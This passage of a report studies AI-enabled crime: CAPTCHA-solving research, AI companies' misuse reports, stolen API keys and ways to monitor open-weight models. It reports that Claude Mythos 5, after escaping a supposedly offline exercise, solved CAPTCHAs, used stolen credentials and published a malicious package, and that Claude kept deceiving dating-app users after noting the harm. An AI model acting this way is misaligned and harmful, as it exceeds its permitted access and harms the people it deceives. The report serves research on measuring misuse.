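Purchases and forum posts show what criminals use, which may lag well behind what the technology can do. Researchers measure the technology itself by building their own solvers and scams. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that in 2016 Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis passed 70.78 percent of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles and 83.5 percent of Facebook's. Software has since become good enough at familiar puzzles that recent studies also examine its cost and how well it works when a site changes the test.

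### A solver that learns from its own work

Salman and Bicakci combined two free models. One is a small detector that another team had trained on reCAPTCHA v2 and published. It sorts pictures into 13 categories, taking about four milliseconds for each. The other is an open-weight model from the Qwen family with seven billion parameters. It can identify objects it wasn't trained to find in CAPTCHAs, but takes over 50 times as long. The program uses the detector's answer when the detector's confidence is high and otherwise sends the picture to the larger model.

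On pictures from 16 categories, such as buses, bridges and boats, the detector alone was right 75.5 percent of the time and the larger model 80.5 percent. Together they reached 85.4 percent, with the larger model processing only 30 percent of the pictures. All 16 categories belong to one type of CAPTCHA, so the result provides little evidence about other types.

The 85.4 percent also refers to single pictures. A typical puzzle has nine, and a solver with that accuracy on each would get all nine right only 24 percent of the time if its errors were independent. But on Google's public demonstration page, the program solved 87.9 percent of 206 puzzles at the first attempt. The picture test was harder because the models had to choose among 16 labels. On the live page they only had to separate one category, such as buses, from everything else, so mistaking a bridge for a palm tree did not affect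 the result.

All 100 live sessions succeeded, in a median time of 35 seconds. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's result of 92.6 percent, also from free models, is consistent with this. But 100 sessions from one home connection don't show how Google would respond to thousands a day.

The program improves with use because the larger model's answers become training examples for the detector. The researchers tested this with three objects the detector had not been trained on. After training on ten pictures of taxis, about two puzzles' worth, it recognised 96 percent of new ones. It recognised only 48 percent of boats after five pictures, since a yacht looks very little like a rowing boat. These are averages over ten runs, but each run used only five test pictures. Training on new objects also made the detector less accurate on the old categories. Its accuracy on them fell by about seven percentage points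 after it learned taxis or tractors from five pictures, and by 17 points after it learned boats.

A CAPTCHA company could defend itself by altering its pictures in ways that people barely notice. Salman and Bicakci designed such alterations against the published detector, and its accuracy fell from 83 percent to zero. The larger model's accuracy fell only from 78.7 to 75 percent, so it could label the altered pictures for retraining the detector. With about 1,800 of these pictures, from roughly 200 puzzles, the detector recovered to 57 percent. In a simulated year with new alterations every month, it recovered to 62 percent on average.

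A perfect teacher made the detector no harder to attack than the larger model did, even though the larger model mislabelled about 30 percent of the altered pictures. The larger model's mistakes made the detector less similar to the copy that the simulated company used to design its next alterations, so those alterations did less damage.

### What this does to a solver's useful life

In the break-even formula, a solver's owner has to recover the cost of building it before the site changes its test. Each repair is much cheaper if the solver relabels and retrains by itself. A business handling a million puzzles a day could collect 200 examples in about 17 seconds, though retraining would take longer.

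The business might also be able to keep running in the meantime by passing some of the work to the larger model, though this makes each answer slower and more expensive. The handoff works only when the detector's confidence falls along with its accuracy. In the simulation, the program passed between 29 and 46 percent of altered pictures to the larger model, which raised accuracy before retraining from 58 to 70 percent.

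However, the simulated company was a fairly weak opponent. It altered the pictures but kept the same puzzle, and it targeted only the detector because it did not know about the larger model. Salman and Bicakci also found that the larger model was too imprecise to train the detector on reCAPTCHA's other main puzzle, in which one large picture is cut into 16 squares. A site could therefore still force an expensive rebuild by changing the structure of its test.

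### Puzzles that general models fail

For *COGNITION*, Wang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models from 2025 on 378 stored CAPTCHAs of 18 types. The models solved an average of 42.3 percent on the first attempt. Clearer instructions raised the average to only 43.4 percent.

The models' success rates varied widely between CAPTCHA types. They averaged over 40 percent on 11 types, including picking out an animal or an unusual object, and below 20 percent on six others, which involved tasks such as adding up dice, clicking icons in order or marking an exact spot. With a 40 percent success rate, an attacker who can try three times will succeed at least once about 78 percent of the time.

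The models often described correctly how to solve a hard puzzle but still got it wrong. GPT-5 explained that it should count only the top faces of some dice, then gave a total of 92 instead of 69. On another puzzle, it described how to follow a path to its end, then clicked more than 700 pixels away.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can solve the easier types of CAPTCHA at "human-like cost", which they put at under 10 cents per success. But the human prices they cite are only 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, and most solving services now charge less than 0.5 cents. A model that costs far less than 10 cents per success could therefore still be more expensive than a worker.

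Training a model specifically to solve CAPTCHAs makes a large difference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaMind*, trained another Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 16,000 computer-generated puzzles of eight types. The model first imitated correct solutions, then practised by trial and error, with rewards for finding the relevant parts of the picture on the harder types. It solved 82.9 percent of new puzzles, while six general models from leading companies averaged between 34 and 47 percent.

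The trained model had an advantage because the same program generated its training and test puzzles. It solved 71 percent of puzzles from real websites. Some of the generated puzzles were probably also easier than those in *COGNITION*. GPT-5 solved 42 percent of the generated dice puzzles but none of the dice puzzles in *COGNITION*, even after seeing worked examples. The largest gain was on sliding puzzles, where the trained model scored 91.5 percent and the best general model scored 44 percent.

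A team led from Alibaba produced CaptchaMind and published its code and data. The team said it did the work because CAPTCHAs stop AI agents from finishing tasks on the web. Companies that want useful agents now have an ordinary commercial reason to pay for research on CAPTCHA-solving, and a solving service can adapt the results without funding the research.

### Tests without a puzzle

Skill at solving puzzles matters less on sites that score visitors silently instead of showing them a puzzle. Ousat and colleagues found reCAPTCHA v3, which works this way, on two-thirds of the sites where they detected a major anti-bot product. The seven solving services they tested passed it only 23 percent of the time on average, though they passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time.

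The researchers also had AI agents try to log in to their test sites, 20 times for each kind of protection. The agents that regularly solved picture puzzles came with dedicated CAPTCHA solvers. The agent Manus failed every time, and Perplexity's Comet refused to fill in the login forms.

On reCAPTCHA v3, whether an agent passed depended mostly on the history of the browser and account, not on the model. Agents that failed in a new browser passed in one with a long record of ordinary use. If this holds outside the researchers' test sites, spammers facing such tests will spend their money on established accounts, and better AI will help them less.

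### Claude Mythos 5 and the odd one out

An incident that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 seems to contradict the high success rates. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration let it reach the real internet. There it tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. This required an email address and an account, and the model spent most of the session getting the package uploaded.

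CAPTCHAs took up much of that effort. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) ("Anthropic's dangerous mistake"), the model read a distorted-text CAPTCHA correctly but had trouble with hCaptcha puzzles that required picking the odd one out. It compared nearly identical crocodiles and frogs for so long, sometimes over two minutes, that its passes expired. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, adds that the model once failed to recognise that a puzzle had opened in a new window. It also kept solving CAPTCHAs for half an hour after creating the email address it needed.

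The transcript is 1,022 pages long, according to Capelouto (2026) in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*. Dellinger quotes the data scientist Colin Fraser as saying that CAPTCHAs made up "like 95%" of it. That offhand estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic's timeline also includes long stretches in which the model looked for a phone number and, later, used stolen credentials.

Dellinger's headline is also too strong, because the model eventually got through. It worked faster, registered an account and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed.

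| Test | System | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *COGNITION* | GPT-5 with clearer instructions | Stored puzzles of 18 types, no time limit | 61% at the first attempt |
| *CaptchaMind* | Six general models | Simulated puzzles of eight types | 34–47% |
| *CaptchaMind* | Small model trained on CAPTCHAs | The same simulated puzzles | 83% |
| Salman and Bicakci | Detector and open-weight model | Live reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page | 88% at the first attempt; median 17 seconds per puzzle |
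| Anthropic's incident | Claude Mythos 5 | Live sites, including hCaptcha | Success after many failures; sometimes over two minutes of reasoning |

The type of puzzle explains part of the difference. Finding every bus in nine photographs is a recognition task, whereas hCaptcha's animal puzzles required comparing similar pictures closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *COGNITION* averaged over 40 percent on puzzles about unusual objects.

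Offline tests count a correct answer however long it takes, but on a live site a slow answer may miss the time limit. GPT-5 spent an average of 92 seconds on each dice puzzle when it had worked examples to study. More reasoning can therefore raise a model's laboratory score while lowering its success on real websites.

The other difference is between general agents and specialised solvers. Salman and Bicakci's program follows fixed steps to find the puzzle, answer it and check whether it passed. Mythos 5 had to work out these steps for itself, and some of its worst delays came from misreading the situation rather than the pictures. An operator could give a general agent a specialised solver, as some of the commercial agents in Ousat's study show.

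Whether this slowness matters depends on how many puzzles the attacker needs to solve. A worker who takes ten seconds per puzzle solves 12 in the two minutes that Mythos 5 sometimes spent on one, so a spammer would choose the worker. An intruder who needs only one account, as Mythos 5 did, can wait two minutes.

In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) contrasts the incident with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of a browser game made of absurd CAPTCHAs. He finds it "hard to know what to believe". Both accounts could be true, because they concern different models and a game made for entertainment may not resemble hCaptcha.

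### Phishing trials

A website accepts or rejects a CAPTCHA answer within seconds, but a phishing message has to be tested on people. In the large study of personalised phishing, tailoring emails to their recipients almost tripled clicks.

Tailoring emails to triple the clicks is worthwhile only if the extra clicks earn more than the tailoring costs. If income also triples, a sender can spend up to twice a generic email's earnings on tailoring each message. For a spammer advertising another firm's pharmacy through Storm, that limit would be about $8 per million emails, whereas tailoring would cost $100 at a hypothetical hundredth of a cent per message. Clicks may also overstate the gain, because some people who open a link will not enter a password.

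Trials of longer conversations have been much smaller. Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment had only 22 volunteers, and its chat program used two hosted models, so it does not show whether an open-weight model would have been as persuasive. The evidence on open-weight models is stronger for CAPTCHAs, since Salman and Bicakci's solver and CaptchaMind both use open-weight models small enough for a criminal to run privately.

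Products sold to criminals did much worse than the researchers' own systems. Participants in Lin and colleagues' survey found phishing messages from criminal AI services easier to recognise than older phishing messages. The studies measured different things, and the criminal services ran on older models. Still, a capable model evidently does not guarantee that someone will build an effective product with it.

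### What laboratory success predicts

Hughes and colleagues doubt that laboratory demonstrations are a good guide to what criminals will do. A research team succeeds if the attack works at all, whereas a criminal business also needs it to be cheaper and more reliable than ready-made scripts or hired workers. The failures of beginners on the forums support this view.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* argues that if a model can already do a job and price is the only obstacle, a laboratory test shows what criminals could do profitably once the price falls. The price of a given level of ability has been falling fast, so an attack that costs ten times too much today may soon become profitable.

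The history of CAPTCHAs gives each side some support. Programs could break most text CAPTCHAs by 2014, and Kuaia was selling automated answers on a very large scale by early 2017. Sivakorn and colleagues published their attack on picture puzzles in 2016, and CapSolver was selling software-generated answers to such puzzles by 2023. Adoption may have come sooner, since 2017 and 2023 are only the dates by which police or researchers had seen these services. Laboratory success came before commercial use in both cases, but it gave little idea of how long the delay would be. Some demonstrated attacks, such as the memory attack Rowhammer, have not been used by criminals at scale.

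Hughes and colleagues' objection also applies less to CAPTCHAs than to malware. A beginner who writes malware with a model has to judge and repair the code himself, but a spammer who buys CAPTCHA answers needs no such skill. One competent seller can therefore bring a laboratory method to thousands of customers. Those customers may not notice the change, so it could easily go unmentioned in forum posts.

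Salman and Bicakci's solver could cost less or more than human workers, depending on whether the seller's engineering keeps the machine busy. Each successful session involved about two puzzles, and classifying the pictures took roughly 1.6 seconds of computing per session if the program processed each puzzle once. On a machine that rents for a hypothetical $1 an hour, that would cost about 45 cents per thousand sessions. If the machine served only one session at a time and sat idle while pages loaded, the cost would be nearly $10. Human services charge $1 to $4.

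Prices and response times for the harder tests could show when a seller has started using a solver like CaptchaMind. The few hCaptcha answers on sale in Ousat's study took well over a minute on the hard setting. If several services began delivering those answers within a few seconds for well under a dollar per thousand, they would probably be using such solvers.

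## What AI companies' misuse reports show and miss

Companies that host AI models can look up what criminals typed into them, which forum posts and spam filters rarely reveal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish some of what they find. Their reports are good evidence of how criminals use hosted models, but weak evidence of how many criminals use them.

### From a flagged request to a published case

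A misuse investigation can start with an alert from the company's own software. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access to its AI service, describes how Microsoft looks for abuse. Some programs check requests and answers for harmful content, and others look for patterns, such as how often a customer's requests produce such content. Staff may then review what the programs flag. If staff confirm repeated abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

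Microsoft's standard content filter covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. AkiraBot's polite advertisements and a romance scammer's first greeting fit none of these categories.

AI companies sometimes learn of misuse from other companies. WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to a group of scammers in Cambodia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Google's Gemini model and its Mandiant business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations.

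Investigators then look for the same operator's other accounts, because a single account may reveal little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a team in Russia that was building software for attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Once investigators have mapped an operation, the company bans the accounts, shares technical clues with other companies and the authorities, and updates its detection software.

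Only some of these cases reach the public. Anthropic's report on bans from December 2025 to August 2026 says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. A request for a thousand ordinary sales messages is neither, so the report can't show what share of misuse is spam.

### Dating apps run by Claude

The main fraud case Anthropic reports involves a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The studio advertised a fully human service, but Anthropic's model Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages and matches. During two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to chat with at least 25,000 users.

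Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. If Claude wrote all of them, replacing it would have taken about 170 workers each sending 1,000 messages a day. The studio hired some people to hold video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. Even these workers mostly chose between replies that another company's model had suggested.

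The studio had therefore automated most of the friendly conversation. None of the scam-compound insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed had seen anyone automate it completely. But a clumsy reply harmed the studio much less than it would harm a compound, because the apps earned money from the chatting itself.

Claude's guardrails did almost nothing to stop the studio. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the conversations did not show that users were paying or that the studio had promised them real people. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, including when users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, but still replied as the invented person.

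Anthropic gives no estimate of users' losses and does not explain how it first noticed the studio. But it says that broader checks for account abuse often catch accounts from the Chinese reseller networks that the studio used. The way the studio obtained its accounts may therefore have been a stronger sign of misuse than the conversations were.

### OpenAI's Cambodian cases

WhatsApp reported the Poipet group to OpenAI. Besides romance and investment fraud, the group ran gambling scams and posed as police to demand fines. Its members used ChatGPT to invent people, translate conversations and make pictures of passports and trading screens.

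They also used it for office work such as recording workers' debts and fines, writing job advertisements for "chatters", and translating discussions that mentioned detention and escape attempts. Such records would never reach victims or spam filters, so they are some of the most useful evidence in the case. They support survivors' accounts of forced labour, although OpenAI could not determine the circumstances of any individual worker.

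OpenAI estimates from the Poipet scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses. One forced worker in Myanmar had about 50,000 targets in a month, so hundreds seems low for a whole network. The Poipet group may have been small, or most of its conversations may not have passed through ChatGPT.

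OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian group, which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The group used both an automated chatbot and messages that people prepared by hand in ChatGPT. OpenAI called this unusual in February, and by April the Chinese studio was running thousands of automated profiles. Two cases chosen partly for their novelty can't show whether this is the start of a trend.

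### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys (access credentials) to make prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service. The keys turned out to be stolen, and some belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group behind the thefts Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access; and users, who made the images. A user typed a description into the group's software, which sent it to a relay server. The relay used a stolen key to pass the request to Microsoft, so it seemed to come from a legitimate customer. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

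Criminals could use stolen keys just as easily to write advertisements or scam messages, although this case did not involve spam or fraud. These uses might attract less attention, because sexual images at least fall into a category that Microsoft's filter covers. The owner of a stolen key knows nothing about the abuse, so they could report the theft only if Microsoft noticed something and emailed them a warning.

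Microsoft's records had other gaps. The company stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days, so by late July 2024 it would normally have deleted those from before late June. Some customers with sensitive data could get permission to switch off abuse monitoring, in which case Microsoft stored none of their prompts. The group's relay recorded its users' prompts and whether the filter had blocked them, so the criminals' own server may have held the best record of who had asked for which image.

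It is also unclear how the group got all the keys. Microsoft's blog post says that members collected exposed credentials from public sources, where programmers sometimes leave keys in published code by mistake. The complaint, however, says the precise method is unknown.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. Members began to blame one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and others sent the lawyers tips. One email claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have been a rival with a reason to exaggerate. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

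These are a plaintiff's allegations, and they include no useful estimate of the damage. The plaintiff claims losses above $5,000, but only because that is the threshold in the federal hacking law the complaint relies on. Three of the accused users did not seem to have made anything prohibited. They may have just wanted free or cheap access to a good model, so the number of people using stolen keys would overstate the number making harmful content.

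### The market for other people's access

Thieves have since used stolen keys in financial crime. Anthropic describes hackers suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment not to publish it. The hackers stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks while they attacked other organisations and continued building an online shop for stolen payment cards.

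Other users hide behind new accounts. Google's May report describes services that open AI accounts automatically, use up the free trials and move on to new accounts. Spammers have used the same trade in bulk accounts for years. Resellers may also put many customers behind one account. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

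The biggest users of fake accounts in Anthropic's report were operators affiliated with Alibaba, another AI developer. Anthropic says they used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The busiest day had nearly 3 million, more than the dating apps produced in two weeks. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has a commercial interest in this accusation.

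If the accusation is correct, AI developers may create much more demand for fake AI accounts than scammers do. Some of the same accounts carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Sellers with enough accounts to supply a technology company with thousands can easily sell a few to spammers as well.

### Why more cases need not mean more misuse

A company detects only a share of the misuse on its service. Suppose that 1,000 criminal operations use a model in one year and the company detects 5 percent of them, or 50. The next year there are only 600 operations, but the company has better software and detects 15 percent, or 90. Detected cases have risen by 80 percent even though misuse has fallen by 40 percent. If the company publishes only its ten most interesting cases each year, readers will see neither change.

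The companies could estimate how many operations they miss by comparing lists from independent sources. Suppose a company's software finds 60 operations, outside tips lead it to 40, and 12 are on both lists. The software has found 30 percent of the operations in the tips. If it finds the same share of all operations, there are 200 in total, and the company has missed 112. The true number would be higher if both methods mostly catch large or careless groups, because the lists would then overlap more than independent lists would.

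None of the fraud cases includes such an estimate, or even the number of accounts the company checked. Anthropic came closer to providing a denominator for biology when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar search for spam and fraud in a random sample of accounts would be more informative than several additional striking cases.

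Without such figures, reports of little misuse are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, apart from one distillation case. The extra safeguards on these models may have worked, criminals may have found cheaper models good enough, or misuse may have escaped detection.

Companies can sometimes find misuse of a competitor's model. Google's May report describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google is highly confident that the criminals used AI to find and exploit the flaw, though probably not Gemini. Their program contained long tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, both typical of AI-written code. This method will miss criminals who are careful enough to delete such comments.

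This case and the ShinyHunters attacks are also more recent than the forum posts in which Hughes and colleagues found little sign of AI-discovered flaws or AI agents. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all the work when one ShinyHunters affiliate copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In both cases the criminals used models presumably built by legitimate companies, so the cases show a serious new use of AI but not that criminals had invented any AI themselves.

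The companies also have a commercial interest in reporting threats. A November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly using teams of AI agents. Google's shorter announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), presents the threat alongside Google's own defence product. When a company admits a failure, as Anthropic did about the dating apps, its account is easier to trust.

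### Where banned users go

Bans may push criminals towards open-weight models. In another hypothetical case, 900 operations use a hosted model and 100 use open-weight models. The provider bans 400 of the 900, and of those 400, 100 give up and 300 move to open-weight models.

| Model used | Operations before the bans | Operations after the bans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 900 | 500 | −44% |
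| Open-weight | 100 | 400 | +300% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |

The provider's logs would show a 44 percent fall, more than four times the real one. The bans might still do more good than the total suggests. If all the operations were equally productive before the bans and the 300 that moved became half as productive, total output would fall by 25 percent.

Many operators already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted in October that this was increasingly common, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated the point in February. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies and a third model to edit pictures. Dividing tasks this way does not show that bans drove operators away from any model, but an operator who already uses several can replace one more easily.

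There is clearer evidence that people send refused requests elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The developer had the platform send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and later ran tests to check that none reached Claude by mistake. Anthropic's logs would contain fewer alarming requests as a result, even if the virologists' interests had not changed. Anthropic does not say whether these requests went to an open-weight model.

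The platform's developer also returned to Claude under new identities within days of being banned. The operators linked to Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. As long as stolen keys and fake accounts are cheap, a banned user can keep using a leading hosted model without buying hardware to run a weaker one.

Some of Anthropic's cases involve models on private computers, used alongside Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped his development work with Claude but not the surveillance.

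None of these cases involves a spammer or fraudster who switched to an open-weight model after a ban. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company's logs look the same whether a banned user switches or gives up. The most direct evidence of switching still comes from the forums, where some members said they had turned to open-weight models as jailbreaks for hosted ones became unreliable.

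A hosted model's abilities can also spread even if none of its users switch to another model. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, a family that includes open-weight versions, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way. A spammer who downloaded an open-weight model trained on Claude's answers could benefit from Claude's abilities without appearing in Anthropic's logs.

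## How misuse of open models could be monitored

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model as files of numbers. The user's computer combines these numbers with the prompt to calculate the reply, one word or part of a word at a time. This calculation does not require contact with the developer, so the developer never receives the prompt or learns who wrote it. The program that does the calculation often comes from someone else, as with Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. According to Forkast, the files for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, take up 1.4 terabytes, and people can copy them and run them on machines with no internet connection. Moonshot could count downloads from its own page, but this would not measure how many people use the model, because one copy may serve thousands of people or none.

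An open-weight model does leave logs when a company runs it for others. Moonshot offers its models on its own website, and a spammer who used them there would be as visible to Moonshot as AkiraBot's operator was to OpenAI. Spammers are more likely to need a host for large models. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the open-weight models in the CAPTCHA experiments, and few spammers own hardware that could run it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the licence requires some businesses selling access to the model to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to require hosts to look for abuse. But a model that runs on a laptop is good enough for most spam, and no host is there to monitor its use.

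### Sites that share models

Many people get their models from Hugging Face or Civitai, public sites where anyone can upload an adapted version. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) audited both sites for models that make deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. On Civitai, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity", and these had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of these targeted real people, 96 percent of whom were women. None of the model pages mentioned consent from the people depicted.

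Four-fifths of the celebrity models used low-rank adaptation. According to online guides, making one this way required as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. One user had uploaded 975 models. Uploaders had received about $1,500 in tips altogether, or four cents per model, although some may have earned money elsewhere. Harmful adaptations can evidently spread without much of a market, so a monitor who looked only for sales would miss them.

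For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, so they judged each model's purpose from its tags and description. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude". The share used for sexual images could be much higher, because Civitai's ban on such images of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid those words. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that uploaders can also hide their intent through the way they train a model. The audit did not cover privately shared models, and download counts do not show how many images people made.

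Staff at sites that host models can see more than outside researchers can, including which accounts upload models and perhaps which download them. Download records would be useful to police, but they would also expose researchers and others with an innocent interest in a model. Public audits also need care, because a list naming deepfake models would help people find them.

Enforcement on one site can also move the problem to another. Civitai later banned all models of real people, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation suggesting that about 5,000 of them then moved to Hugging Face, equal to roughly a seventh of the number of celebrity models in the audit. The ban may still have reduced use of these models, but anyone monitoring only Civitai would have overestimated its effect.

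Audits work fairly well for deepfakes because uploaders usually name the target. They would work much less well for spam and fraud, since a model adapted to write sales emails could belong to a spammer or a shop. Even the label "uncensored" reveals little about a model's purpose. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that a pilot test found almost no guardrails in "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests, but this doesn't show what people use them for.

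### Rented computers

People who lack the hardware to run a model can rent it from a cloud company. The company knows who pays, which machines they use and for how long, and it can switch those machines off. It does not normally inspect what customers do with them.

Spam needs too little computing to stand out in such records. Suppose one rented graphics card runs a small model that writes five short messages a second. In a day it would write 432,000, enough for a different message to each of AkiraBot's 420,000 targets. A record of one graphics card rented for a day could just as easily come from a student's project. The customer may also have used a stolen payment card, in which case the name on the account is wrong.

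To find a spammer on its own, a company that rents out machines would have to inspect its customers' prompts. That would expose the work of hospitals and law firms that rent machines to avoid sending their data to an AI company. Acting on specific complaints would intrude far less on privacy, but someone would first have to trace the spam to the machine.

### Scans for exposed servers

Outsiders can find some privately run models by scanning the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can open it to everyone by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelOne's SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 publicly accessible Ollama servers in 130 countries. About 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for three-quarters of all sightings, while 36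 percent appeared only once.

The scan showed which models each server offered and sometimes its standing instructions. On at least 201 servers, or about one in 870, these instructions told the model to ignore its guardrails. The true number is probably higher because the researchers could read only some of the instructions. Almost half the servers could also use outside tools, for example to run code.

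None of this is evidence of crime. SentinelLABS warns that strangers could use the servers to write spam at the owners' expense, but describes no case in which anyone did. Yet the AI-generated summary in the OECD AI Incidents Monitor's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models for scams and phishing. Researchers who count incidents from such databases may therefore count warnings as crimes.

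The number of servers found also depends heavily on the method. An earlier study, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600. A scan of only Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens) would have missed more than a quarter of them. The later total is over 16 times as large, but it includes every server that appeared even once in 293 days, so it does not show that the number grew that much.

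Scans mostly find careless owners, because a careful criminal would keep Ollama's default setting, which blocks connections from other machines. Probably few of these owners have done anything wrong. Between 16 and 19 percent of the servers had no clear network classification, which makes their owners harder to contact. A cloud company can shut down an exposed machine, but often nobody has similar authority over a computer in someone's home. Scanning also intrudes on privacy, because researchers query private machines without permission and may read confidential instructions. Publishing the addresses would help anyone who wanted free computing.

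### Decoy servers

Decoys could show whether criminals use exposed servers. Security companies and universities could set up machines that look like carelessly exposed models and record what strangers ask them to do. A scan would not capture these requests.

A few hundred decoys might be enough. Suppose spammers choose at random among the 23,000 persistent servers and researchers add 230 decoys. A spammer who used 100 servers would then have about a 63 percent chance of using at least one decoy. But experienced criminals might test for decoys and avoid them, and those with their own hardware would not need a stranger's server. The decoys would therefore disproportionately record requests from people short of money or skill.

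The researchers would also have to decide how the decoy should respond. If it wrote a usable scam message, they would be helping a fraudster, but if it always refused, the fraudster would leave. Some prompts would contain victims' names or stolen data, so the researchers would need strict rules about what to keep.

### Forum listings

In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, criminologist Benoît Dupont, who co-wrote an earlier forum study, suggests measuring what share of malicious products on forums, markets and Telegram channels are advertised as using AI. Sellers are unlikely to hide their use of AI because it helps them compete. If the share passed certain thresholds, researchers could say with more confidence that criminals had moved from experiments to industrial use. Police and security companies could collect the same figures.

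Dupont adds that advertising does not mean adoption. The share could rise because sellers exaggerate, as OnlyFake's creator may have done when he advertised "neural networks". One busy seller can also distort the result, as happened in Lin and colleagues' search of underground markets, so counting sellers would be better than counting listings. The share might also fall once AI becomes so common that sellers stop mentioning it.

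A more serious problem is that Hughes and colleagues found criminals mostly using mainstream products, which they don't need to buy from other criminals. AkiraBot's operator, who used OpenAI's model directly, would not have affected the index, and neither would someone who downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face.

Members of the forums in Dupont's study also knew that AI companies could read their prompts. Some advised others to change accounts often, and some preferred to run models offline. Publicity about monitoring could encourage more members to run models offline. Researchers who monitor the forums also collect posts from members who have committed no crime, which reduces those members' privacy.

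### Victim reports and payments

Dupont also suggests watching for rises in reported scams, intercepted phishing messages and new accounts on the platforms that scammers use. These signals appear whether the scammer used a hosted model, an open-weight model or human workers. Police found the CAPTCHA service Kuaia through one victim's complaint. Police forces, banks and consumer agencies receive such complaints, but outside researchers rarely see them quickly. Dupont says the reports need to be available in real time.

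Victim reports are an imperfect measure of model misuse. Victims can rarely tell whether a model wrote to them, and reports may also rise because of a publicity campaign or a simpler complaint form. Reports are more useful when agencies can link them. If 1,000 people mention the same web address or bank account, investigators can pursue one large operation instead of 1,000 small losses. Reports from romance scam victims may include months of intimate conversation, so agencies should share only the details that help to link cases.

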